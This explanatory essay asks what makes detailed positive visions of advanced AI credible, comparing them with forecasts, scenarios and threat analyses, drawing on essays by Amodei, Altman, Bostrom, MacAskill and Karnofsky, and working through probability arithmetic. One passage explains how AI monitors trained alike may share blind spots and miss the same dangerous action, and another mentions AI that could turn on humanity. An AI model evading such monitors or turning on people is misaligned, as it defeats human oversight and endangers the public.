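# What makes a detailed positive vision of advanced AI credible

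## Positive visions, forecasts and threat analyses of advanced AI

A positive vision of advanced AI describes a future with such AI that its author thinks good and wants readers to aim for. Writers use different terms for advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a human can do, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds the best humans at all of it. Dario Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" and, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that beats Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and runs as millions of fast copies. Transformative AI is a looser term for any AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more.

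People have promised that advanced AI will end most diseases, poverty and the need to work, and have warned that it could cause human extinction. Nobody can yet check which of these predictions will come true, so a reader has to ask what kind of claim a text makes and what would count against it.

### Four kinds of text

A forecast is a statement of what is likely to happen, ideally with a probability and a date. A scenario is one of several internally consistent stories of how the future could unfold, and its author does not claim that it is the most likely one. Climate scientists have long distinguished the two. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate change, describes scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods" and uses the word "forecast" only for the outcomes that people consider most likely. A threat analysis is an account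 of how advanced AI could cause serious harm, usually with a mechanism and a remedy.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that an AI system can design drugs against tuberculosis. (Every name, number and date in the next four paragraphs is made up.)

A forecaster might give a 35% chance that by the end of 2034 at least one national regulator will have approved a tuberculosis drug that an AI system designed without a human chemist. Anyone can check this forecast in 2035. A single miss proves little, because events with a 35% chance usually don't happen. But over a hundred such forecasts, a reader can see whether the events the forecaster gave a 35% chance happened about 35% of the time.

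A scenario would start from a supposition, for example that AI systems produce hundreds of promising molecules a year while regulators leave clinical trials unchanged. There are too few patients for all the trials, so a queue forms. By 2036 companies are bidding against each other for trial sites in India, and the first new drug reaches Mumbai in 2039. A second scenario would suppose that regulators accept shorter trials, and perhaps a third that most of the molecules turn out to be useless. A queue that vanished halfway through for no reason would refute the first scenario, but the failure of a drug to reach Mumbai in 2039 would not.

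A positive vision could use the same material to describe a world in 2040 where nobody dies of tuberculosis. A nurse in a village clinic in Malawi records a patient's cough on a phone, gets a diagnosis within a minute and hands over two weeks of pills, where the old treatment took months. The pills are free because forty governments bought out the patent in 2033. The author thinks this would be a good world and wants readers to help bring those governments together to agree on the buyout.

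A threat analyst would point out that a system able to work out which molecules kill a bacterium may also be able to work out which changes would protect it. A small group with a laboratory could use that knowledge to make a strain that no drug can treat. To prevent this, the analyst would propose that AI companies restrict who can use the system and that firms selling synthetic DNA check their orders. The analysis fails if the group could not make the strain this way, or if these measures would not stop them.

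Published texts often mix these types. Amodei sketches what the world might look like "if everything goes right", which is a conditional picture, but soon afterwards he calls the essay's contents predictions. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, distinguishes exploratory scenarios, which project present trends and forces into a range of plausible futures, from target-seeking scenarios, which begin with an objective and look for pathways to it. One way to find such pathways is backcasting, which starts from the desired future and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. The patent buyout of 2033 is one such step, and without it the village clinic scene would not show how that future came about.

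The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has written more than one of these kinds of document and labels each one. Semafor summarised its *AI 2027* as a gloomy prediction that humanity does not survive if AI progress continues unchecked. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list and a positive vision. A reader who mistook *Plan A* for a forecast could wrongly dismiss it because the two governments will probably not follow it.

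Forecasts can estimate how likely a good future is without describing it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and Stewart, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It found that 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. These percentages show that researchers disagreed with one another and that many were themselves uncertain, but they don't describe what it would be like to live in an extremely good outcome.

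### Who has published positive visions

The best-known visions come from the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published "The Intelligence Age" for a general audience on his personal website on 23 September 2024. In Fortune, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) lists its main promises as "massive prosperity", a repaired climate, a space colony and the discovery of all of physics.

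Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published *Machines of Loving Grace* on his own website the following month, also for readers without technical training. It covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, in five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and Amodei's is about ten thousand.

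New positive visions of advanced AI have continued to appear, including from people who wrote earlier ones. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg sets out Meta's philosophy that individual people, rather than a few institutions, should hold superintelligence and decide what to do with it.

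Philosophers have written for a different purpose. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with what might happen if AI development goes wrong. In the 525-page *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that it goes right and that human labour becomes obsolete, and asks what people would then live for. William MacAskill's short essay *Viatopia*, published by the research organisation Forethought on 7 January 2026, opens a series on what society should steer by and is written for readers already concerned with what should follow superintelligence. In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), Cave proposes a "pragmatic utopianism" informed by the disasters of the twentieth century. Cave directs a research centre at Cambridge, but the essay appeared in September on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to Google's AI company, so philosophers' visions and company visions are not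 entirely separate.

Foundations and non-profits mostly pay or invite other people to create positive visions. Early in 2022 the Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on catastrophic risks, offered $100,000 in prizes for worlds set in 2045, in which AGI has existed for at least five years and the future looks bright. Anyone could enter, but each entry needed a timeline from 2022 with two events and a data point for each year, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to fourteen prompts and an original piece of art, music or video. The institute hoped to get people thinking more positively and to find collaborators and ideas for its own policy work.

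In August 2025 the Foresight Institute published *AI Pathways*, two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers for people who think about AI strategy. In one, society gets most of the benefits of AI from controllable tools that have little ability to act on their own. In the other, progress is decentralised and favours defensive technologies. The institute posted questions about milestones in each scenario on the forecasting website Metaculus, so parts of the scenarios can be scored as forecasts, though the whole scenarios cannot.

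### Three questions about credibility

When people call one of these visions credible or not credible, they may be judging any of three things: whether the future it describes could happen, whether that future would be good and for whom, and whether the author is stating a considered belief or serving an interest.

A plausible future needs known or arguable causes that lead to it from the present, but it doesn't have to be probable. The rules of the 2022 contest required entries to be plausible, but not to describe the most probable future. Some readers of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that an entry could be plausible under the other rules. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and so thought that no recognisable world could still exist five years after AGI.

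Another commenter worried that entrants who must produce a good ending will be tempted to set the things nobody controls, such as how fast AI improves or how hard it is to make safe, to "easy mode". The commenter compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. They would have written about a milder virus and better masks, and a government that relied on those stories would have planned badly. On this view, a vision can include a difficult plan, since people can still aim for it, but it shouldn't assume good luck. That seems right, and readers can check whether a vision assumes good luck without knowing how likely the whole story is.

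A future can pass that test and still be one that many people would not want. The patients in the tuberculosis vision plainly gain, but taxpayers in forty countries have paid for it, and a reader might ask what happens to clinics in the countries that did not join. The contest made entrants address such questions by requiring them to give the life expectancy of the richest 1% and of the poorest 20%, and to name human rights that are worse respected in their world than in 2022. Bostrom's book is almost entirely about whether a future is good, since it assumes from the start that the technical and political problems have gone away. Hammerton (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, a review of the book, jokes that Bostrom has moved from the existential threat of AI to the existentialist one.

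Readers of company essays tend to ask first about the author's motives. Amodei anticipated this, writing that AI companies which talk about the benefits of AI can come off like propagandists, and also that he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely". *One Person, One Bot* (2025) quotes his hopes for democracy and calls them "true and inspiring", and in the same sentence calls them part of a global campaign that serves the owners of the technology. Both descriptions can be correct, since an author can believe a claim and also profit when others believe it.

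A positive vision can also come from someone who has no AI company to promote and doesn't expect the vision to come true. In *Imagine a World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the contest, one entrant says that AGI will probably come much more slowly than in the entrant's own story, and that it is "extremely contrived" for AGI to come even that fast and for people to handle it well enough to survive.

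So answering one question does not settle the others. If the head of a drug company had written the tuberculosis vision, readers would have reason to check who gets paid in 2033. But the author's financial interest, or lack of one, would not settle whether a two-week treatment is chemically possible.

### Views on whether and how to write them

There are five competing views on what to do about positive visions. One is to analyse threats first. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) traces the strongest version of this view to Bostrom's "Maxipok", the principle that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming focus of anyone who wants to improve humanity's long-term prospects. MacAskill and Assadi reject it. Amodei argues instead that people should write detailed visions, because a concrete picture advances discussion more than a hedged and abstract one.

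The philosopher Karl Popper opposed blueprint utopias, meaning fixed designs for an ideal society that somebody then carries out. He recommended piecemeal engineering, which means fixing the most urgent evils one at a time and learning from each attempt. MacAskill takes a position between these two. He would describe only "viatopia", his term for good conditions that put a society on track for a near-best future. Scenario planners would judge any vision as one scenario among several. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, for example, describes each scenario as one alternative image of how the future might unfold, and a set of scenarios as a way to help people understand a complex system.

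These views are partly compatible. Amodei says in the same essay that he and Anthropic will probably keep talking mostly about risks. In January 2026 he published a sequel devoted to them, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning to the world. Cave asks for utopias but wants humility in them, which partly reflects Popper's side of the argument.

Other critics stay out of this debate because they read company visions as claims to authority. Their main concept is the sociotechnical imaginary, a publicly performed, institutionally backed vision of a desirable future to be reached through science and technology. Barkett applies it to the essays by Altman and Amodei and, without judging whether their projections are accurate, asks how people outside the companies could contest them. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines 14 texts by AI executives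 from 2017 to 2025. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare a threat analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, with the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology and a statement by researchers who study AI's present harms. They conclude that all three camps treat the path of the technology as largely fixed, and that each in its own way narrows the choices that governments think they have.

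## Why threat analyses outnumber rigorous positive accounts

MacAskill complains at the start of his essay on viatopia that "almost no one" has a positive vision of what should come after superintelligence, even though companies are racing to build it. This seems at odds with what AI executives publish. Pérez-Urbina analysed their texts and found that belief in an almost utopian future was one of the two themes they expressed most. Barkett found that Altman and Amodei promise much the same transformation in different styles.

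In a footnote to the newsletter version of his Forethought essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill notes that Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have named benefits of AI such as cures for diseases, better mental health, abundance and very good education. He thinks such lists fall far short of a complete vision, because AGI will transform society and not just make the present one richer and healthier. He credits Bostrom, for *Deep Utopia* and *Letter from Utopia*, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, with parts of the answer. Drexler uses "Paretopia" for a world in which AI produces so much that most people gain more by helping to create the abundance than by fighting for a larger share of it.

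With its footnote, the claim is that almost nobody has a *complete* vision, which is much weaker than saying that almost nobody has any vision.

### What the counts show

No one appears to have directly counted positive and negative scenarios for advanced AI. Two studies counted something similar, and neither found that pessimists dominate.

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies published from 2010 through 2024. Of the 768 about human well-being, 46% portrayed AI as mainly harmful and 44% as mainly beneficial. Of the 523 about the environment, 82% were positive. The balance varied a lot by topic. 65% of the studies on existential risk and 57% of those on inequality were negative, while 55% of those on income were positive.

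These studies cover AI of every kind, so they can't settle a claim about superintelligence, but a pattern in the environmental ones is relevant. Of the studies on a single application, such as a smart electricity grid, 92% were positive, compared with only 53% of those on systemic effects, such as whether people use more energy once it becomes cheaper. It seems easier to be optimistic about whether a tool does its job than about how its widespread use will affect society. The literature on threats wasn't especially rich in data either, since 86% of the studies on existential risk were purely conceptual.

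*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, dating from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. The study found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones on existential risk. Optimistic conclusions outnumbered pessimistic ones by 66 to 36 on jobs and by 36 to 29 on human relationships.

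The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample, but how the study defines an optimistic conclusion matters more. It counts the AI researcher Yann LeCun as an optimist because he thinks that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He may be right, but he gives only reasons not to expect a terrible future and doesn't describe a good one.

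Fuller descriptions of good outcomes are hard to find. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 computing papers that use scenarios to explore new technologies, 21 of them mainly about AI. It identifies five purposes for the scenarios, one of which is to anticipate threats. None is to specify a good outcome, though two come close: finding out what people need and value, and helping marginalised groups imagine future technology.

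Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a similar search in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*. He hoped to find social scientists working out what arrangements would suit a much richer world, but the only relevant field he found was utopian studies, which has its roots in literary criticism. When he asked people at its annual conference why they had come, a common answer was that it was close by. Much of the discussion there was about dystopias.

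Even writers who discuss both threats and good outcomes can describe the threats in much more detail. In *Why Public Intellectuals Promote an Overly Simplistic Future*, Alex Fergnani gives the example of the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who explains in detail how a refrigerator could come to know its owner better than the owner's partner does, but offers little more than vague suggestions for global cooperation when he turns to the good outcome. Fergnani is just as critical of the threat stories, complaining that well-known people who warn of extinction rarely spell out the chain of events that would lead to it from today's language models.

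So promises of benefits and optimistic verdicts about risk are common. Rigour is scarce on both sides. Very few accounts describe a whole society after advanced AI and explain how its parts would work together, who would gain, and how it could come about from the present.

### The case for putting threats first

The shortage of positive accounts might not matter much. If advanced AI kills everyone or makes a dictatorship permanent, nobody gets another chance to choose. As long as people avoid those outcomes, they can work out what a good society looks like later, with more knowledge and probably with AI to help them. On this view, examining threats is more urgent than writing a positive vision.

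Threat work also needs less agreement. A libertarian and a socialist want very different societies, but both can support a rule that firms selling synthetic DNA must check their orders. People who expect a good future can also work on threats. Most of the researchers Grace and Stewart surveyed were optimists, yet they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority.

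Amodei gave four reasons in 2024 why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. First, he thought market forces would bring the basic technology and "many (not all)" of its benefits anyway, whereas people's actions could greatly change the likelihood of the risks. Second, he thought a company that praises its own product can look like it is spreading propaganda, and that doing too much of this is bad for the soul. Third, he disliked the grandiosity of AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Fourth, he thought talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the subject feel like science fiction, which leads people to take it less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable.

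Three of these reasons are about how the speaker comes across. They may be good reasons for the head of an AI company to keep quiet, apart from any financial interest. But a university economist has no AI to sell and can leave out topics like space travel. Only the leverage argument gives everyone a reason to work on threats instead.

That argument depends on the benefits arriving anyway, and Amodei's own essay casts doubt on this for almost everything except invention. He is confident about new medicines. He notes that new drugs generally reach patients once developed, and that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities. For the poorest countries, though, he guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could arrive within five to ten years, and says this would take a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy.

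His figures for economic growth show how much could depend on that effort. He imagines the developing world growing by 20% a year, with ten points coming from technologies that spread naturally and ten from better economic decisions that governments make with AI's help. He calls this a dream scenario, not the default. Sub-Saharan Africa produces about $2,000 per person a year. If the population stayed the same, ten years of 20% growth would raise that to about $12,400, compared with about $5,200 at the 10% that might come from technology spreading naturally.

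Amodei is even less hopeful about politics. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour democracy and peace, and notes that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. He expects AI to become so cheap and capable in the long run that the present economic system stops making sense, and he thinks nobody has done a good job of envisioning what would replace it.

Human decisions could change all of these matters, so by Amodei's own criterion they deserve attention. MacAskill similarly fears that without a positive vision, society will get whatever market and geopolitical forces produce, and he sees little reason to think this would be nearly as good as it could be. He doesn't show that it would turn out badly, but Amodei's list of things that won't happen by default gives his worry some support. The leverage argument is a poor reason not to ask who will get cures for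 cancer, though it is a decent reason not to write another essay about the cures themselves.

### One path to harm, many conditions for success

Another explanation is that positive accounts are harder to defend. Somebody who warns of a threat needs to show only that one path to harm is open, while somebody who describes a good society has to show that many things would hold at once.

Suppose that a good future needs ten conditions. AI systems have to do what their makers intend, nobody may use them to make a plague, no government may use them to stay in power forever, people who lose their jobs must still have an income, and so on. Give each condition a 90% chance, and suppose they are independent, so that success in one gives no information about the others. The chance that all ten hold is

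0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Each condition looks fairly safe, but at least one fails about two times in three. For a 90% chance that all of them hold, each would need about a 99% chance of holding.

The threat analyst can use the same numbers. If each of ten independent paths to harm has a 10% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 65%. The analyst also needn't defend the whole list, because one convincing path is enough to justify acting on it. Amodei reasons this way about biological weapons in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on risks. He writes that the motive to kill as many people as possible may be extremely rare, but "it only has to materialize once".

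The 35% figure depends heavily on assuming that the conditions are independent and that a failure is final. The table keeps every condition at 90% and changes only those two assumptions.

| What is assumed | Chance that all ten conditions hold |
|---|---|
| The conditions are independent and failures are final | 35% |
| One common cause decides all ten together | 90% |
| Competent government, which is 80% likely, gives each condition a 97% chance; otherwise each has a 62% chance | 59% |
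| The failures never coincide, so that exactly one always happens | 0% |
| The conditions are independent, but people repair half of all failures | 60% |
| The conditions are independent, but people repair nine failures in ten | 90% |

In a real society, the conditions are probably not independent. A government that can regulate AI companies well is also likely to be better at supporting the unemployed, and such correlations raise the chance that all of the conditions are met. But conditions can also conflict. Amodei thinks taking time to build AI carefully is in tension with keeping democracies ahead of autocracies, and if so, success at one makes failure at the other more likely.

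Safeguards are weaker when their failures are correlated. Some people hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check. Amodei replies that companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may share the same flaws. If five monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, all five will miss the same action once in 100,000 times if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their blind spots are identical.

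Whether people can repair failures matters at least as much, and it is one of the main points on which experts disagree. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will become more capable and whether its failures will be recoverable. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy says an existential risk allows no second chance. Someone who agrees with LeCun could accept all ten conditions and still be an optimist.

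Bad news is not always easier to defend than good news. A detailed threat story also depends on many steps and can fail at any of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), in its discussion of *AI 2027*, reports sceptics' objection that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Amodei avoids this problem in his risk essay by declining to give a "specific narrow story" of how AI might turn on humanity. He argues only that the combination of intelligence, independent action and poor controllability makes such a turn plausible. Arguing that *some* route to a good future exists, without saying which, would be about as easy. On the podcast, the pessimists' conclusions rested on slightly more premises than the optimists', with an average of 5.85 against 5.47.

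The arithmetic is the same for threat analyses and positive accounts. In the example, closing one of the ten paths to harm for certain cuts the chance of harm from 65% to 61%, which is the same change as raising the chance of success from 35% to 39% by securing one of the ten conditions. A threat analyst can stop at claiming that four-point improvement. Anyone who claims that a set of remedies would make the world safe has to show that they close every path, which is as hard as defending a description of a good society. A positive account that only explained how to secure one condition, such as an income for people without work, would therefore be no harder to defend than an ordinary threat analysis.

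### Why described utopias put people off

Readers may also dislike a positive account once it is written. Karnofsky thinks this is a large part of why so few people describe utopias. He asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopias, some from existing writing and some his own, and none averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale.

The best-scoring version was about freedom. In it, people may do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything and choose their children's education, and technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want. They also have strong friendships and enjoy their days. Karnofsky had not expected this version to win, since most of his respondents identified with the political left. A utopia he had built around government scored very badly.

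He gives three reasons why utopias sound bad. They sound *dull* because they lack conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction from dealing with challenges. They sound *homogeneous* because it's hard to describe people living in very different ways, so writers end up describing one way of life that suits only a few. And they sound *alien* because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily name, and they notice when those things are missing.

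Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. The members work about four hours a day at jobs they choose and have the rest of the day for music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky admits that each sentence of the summary he read sounds like an improvement on life today. But he can't help picturing fake smiles, and people playing half-hearted tennis while wondering what it's all for. Then he learns that the members raise their children communally and frown on saying thank you, and the community starts to remind him of *Brave New World*.

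The survey is rough, and Karnofsky concedes that polling people about utopias may be goofy. It also tested short descriptions, not long arguments about AI. Perhaps its most useful result, reported in his follow-up essay, is that single features of a good world, such as "no one goes hungry" or the absence of violent conflict, scored 4.5 or higher. People agree much more about these features than about any complete vision that contains them, perhaps because each added detail can put someone off. Threat analysts don't have this problem because the futures they describe don't need to appeal to anyone.

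An author could leave out the details and promise only freedom and choice, as the philosopher Robert Nozick did with a framework in which people move between communities of their own making. But Karnofsky says readers can't picture such a place and it doesn't move them. His *Visualizing Utopia* tries to solve this by offering a range of worlds. The most conservative is today's world without cancer, which hardly anyone would refuse but which isn't very inspiring. In the most radical, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people find horrible.

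Between them, he describes a world where nobody has to work for food or medical care, and where people make and enjoy elaborate art and games. One "song" lets the listener live through fifty years of somebody's life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart, and ends in a bar where a band is playing exactly the right tune. People still compete, get jealous and fail. In a more radical variant, nearly everyone is calmer, and he notes that this world already sounds a bit duller and stranger.

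The last option is a waiting room with four doors, one to each of these worlds. Citizens choose a door and how they will reconsider their choice, for instance by forgetting the waiting room and finding themselves back in it after ten years. Anyone can design and add another world. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, although none of the four worlds satisfies him on its own.

It seems to help with appeal, but it doesn't make the worlds more plausible, because he assumes as much wealth, technology and good policy as each one needs. This fits his aim of convincing readers that a future they would like exists somewhere on the range. He expects people to get there through many small decisions and experiments, which he thinks is a much better method than arguing about designs.

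A related distinction is between concrete and sublime utopias. Concrete ones describe life on a human scale, with particular customs and working hours. Sublime ones, such as Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, present the best future as far beyond present understanding, and hint at it by asking readers to recall the best moments of their lives and imagine going much further in the same direction.

Another worry about concrete utopias, distinct from Karnofsky's, is that they are too small and too familiar, though they may be attractive enough. Bostrom once imagined the great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and noting, as a point in favour, that they could have a lot of bananas. They would have been right, but they would have missed nearly everything else that came with being human. MacAskill objects to lists of cures and riches for much the same reason. Sublime utopias avoid this mistake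 but risk having no content, like a heaven described only as union with God. A critic also cannot check a promise of something better than anyone can imagine.

### Amodei's two essays compared

Amodei has written at length about both the benefits and the risks of powerful AI, and defined it in the same words each time. Readers can therefore compare whether he is more specific about the risks than about the benefits.

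On biology, he is about equally specific in both essays about how things would happen. In 2024 he argued that perhaps more than half of progress in the field comes from roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and could have made many of them years earlier, which suggests to him that talent limits the rate. Millions of AI researchers might therefore raise that rate at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that they could fit 100 years into one, since experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others. One strength of this argument is that a biologist could dispute any of its steps.

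In 2026 Amodei argued that very few people have been able to make a biological weapon, and that the people with the skill seldom have the motive. An AI that guides an unskilled person through the process would remove this protection. An expert could dispute steps in this argument, and Amodei himself raises what he considers the best objection, which is that disturbed individuals may not have the patience for a project that takes months.

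The larger difference is that Amodei makes more specific proposals for dealing with threats, including who should act and sometimes what it costs. He proposes that companies run filters to block dangerous answers about biological weapons, and reports that the filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He also supports compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genes, citing an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. In the 2024 essay, he says that AI developers and policymakers should help bring new medicines to poor countries, but names no programme or budget.

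The contrast has exceptions. The hopeful essay does contain one developed political strategy, in which a coalition of democracies secures the AI supply chain, keeps advanced chips from its adversaries, and shares the benefits with countries that support it. In the risk essay, Amodei sets out defences against four of his five categories of risk, but for the fifth, the indirect effects of very rapid progress, he only hopes that trustworthy AI will help people anticipate the problems. This category includes whether people will still have a sense of purpose.

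In both essays, he is least specific about how people would live once the economy no longer needed their work. In 2024 he mentioned a universal basic income, which he suspected would be only a small part of the answer, and an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to humans. In 2026 he proposed better data on job losses, more philanthropy and progressive taxation. He called all of these ways to buy time, and hoped that AI would help to restructure markets before it ran out. He also argued that more than money is at stake, because democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. If that stops being true, ordinary citizens may lose their influence over government as well as their wages.

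## The case for writing detailed positive visions

People who write detailed positive visions mostly think that fear alone is not enough to guide people. Amodei chooses to talk mostly about risks, but he also thinks people need something to fight for, an outcome good enough for everyone that they will put aside their quarrels to reach it. Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers who published *Positive visions for AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, complain that hopes for AI have shrunk as the technology has come closer. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI openly set out to build AGI. Now safety researchers concentrate on preventing extinction, and people who work on policy avoid talking about radical benefits for fear of looking weird.

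Rudolf and Florence also worry that people can bring about a disaster by dwelling on it. In the Greek myth, Oedipus's father ordered his son's death because of a prophecy that the boy would kill him. Oedipus survived, grew up without knowing who his father was, and killed him. Their modern example is Altman, who has said that he became interested in AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers about it. This suggests that a warning can backfire, but it is a weak reason to prefer positive visions to warnings, because a glowing description of superintelligence might recruit even more people to build it.

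The argument from decisions is better. Anyone who has to decide whether to slow AI down must compare losses with gains, and can't do that if nobody has described the gains. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) puts cancer deaths at more than 188,000 a week, which is about 9.8 million a year. Suppose that superintelligence would cure every cancer at once, and that a government could make it safer by delaying it for a year. With about 8.2 billion people alive, and counting only their lives, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than

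9.8 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.12 percentage points.

That is a low bar, and somebody who thinks the risk is large would still choose the delay. But somebody who pictured only extinction wouldn't have noticed the bar at all. Picturing the gain doesn't commit anyone to haste. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley quoted in Transformer, has a roughly one in four chance of breast cancer because of her genes, but she would still wait a little longer for a cure if that meant a more careful approach to AI.

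Finally, other people can correct a concrete account. Amodei expects to have many details wrong, and calls his essay a starting prompt for a group of biologists, economists and other experts who could write a better one. On cancer, for example, he notes that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, so medicine was already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. He thinks cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases are possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 87% in 100 years and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%, so the larger cuts would need more than the current trend. He also points to drugs that stop tumours at an early stage and treatments fitted to the genome of each cancer. These ideas are specific enough for an oncologist to assess, unlike a bare promise that AI will cure cancer.

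### How Amodei estimates the speed of progress

Amodei's five to ten years begin when powerful AI exists, so he defines it carefully. By his definition, the system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person could do remotely through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

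He argues that such a country would not transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the view that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that it would add very little.

To find a position in between, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker, and it depends on what else is available. An air force with ten planes and ten pilots gains nothing by hiring an eleventh pilot. Amodei proposes to think about the marginal returns to *intelligence* in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with each task, and how soon. He guesses that five things would hold back even a very intelligent system.

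| What limits intelligence | Amodei's example | How intelligence might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of the physical world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another | New methods that replace animal experiments with work on cells |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Faster construction of a bigger accelerator |
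| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another | Hardly at all |
| Human constraints | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | A better trial system, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

The last column matters because Amodei expects these limits to constrain progress most at first and less later, as AI finds ways around some of them. He names the economist Tyler Cowen as a careful thinker who has raised the pessimistic view. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agreeing with much of the essay. His disagreement falls in one row of the table. He thought human imperfections, institutions and laws were more binding than Amodei does, so he expected slower progress.

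### From more discoveries to a century of biology

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, assuming that AI makes major discoveries ten times as often. He argues that talent limits the rate of discovery, and his evidence includes successful projects that began as scrappy afterthoughts and the history of CRISPR. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks that most big discoveries don't depend on one another, so a thousand projects can run at once, even though each may still take years.

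Hindsight makes this evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. CRISPR looks like an obvious missed chance because it worked, and nobody keeps a list of the neglected bacterial curiosities that would have produced nothing useful. A cleverer researcher would presumably have been better at picking which curiosities to pursue, but it's hard to say how much better.

The weaker step comes afterwards. By Amodei's own estimate these discoveries drive something over half of progress, and he says that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them. Suppose they drive exactly half, and AI makes that half ten times faster but leaves the rest alone. If the two halves simply add up, progress as a whole runs at

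0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times

its old speed, and ten years bring 55 years of progress, which is still inside his range. But perhaps every new treatment needs both, first a discovery and then an equal amount of slow work to turn it into something a doctor can use. Then the speed is

1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) ≈ 1.8 times,

and ten years bring only 18. Economists call the slow steps in such a chain weak links, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that they will tame the growth explosion that some people expect from AI. Amodei can reply that powerful AI would speed up the slow work too, and most of the argument with specialists is about whether it could.

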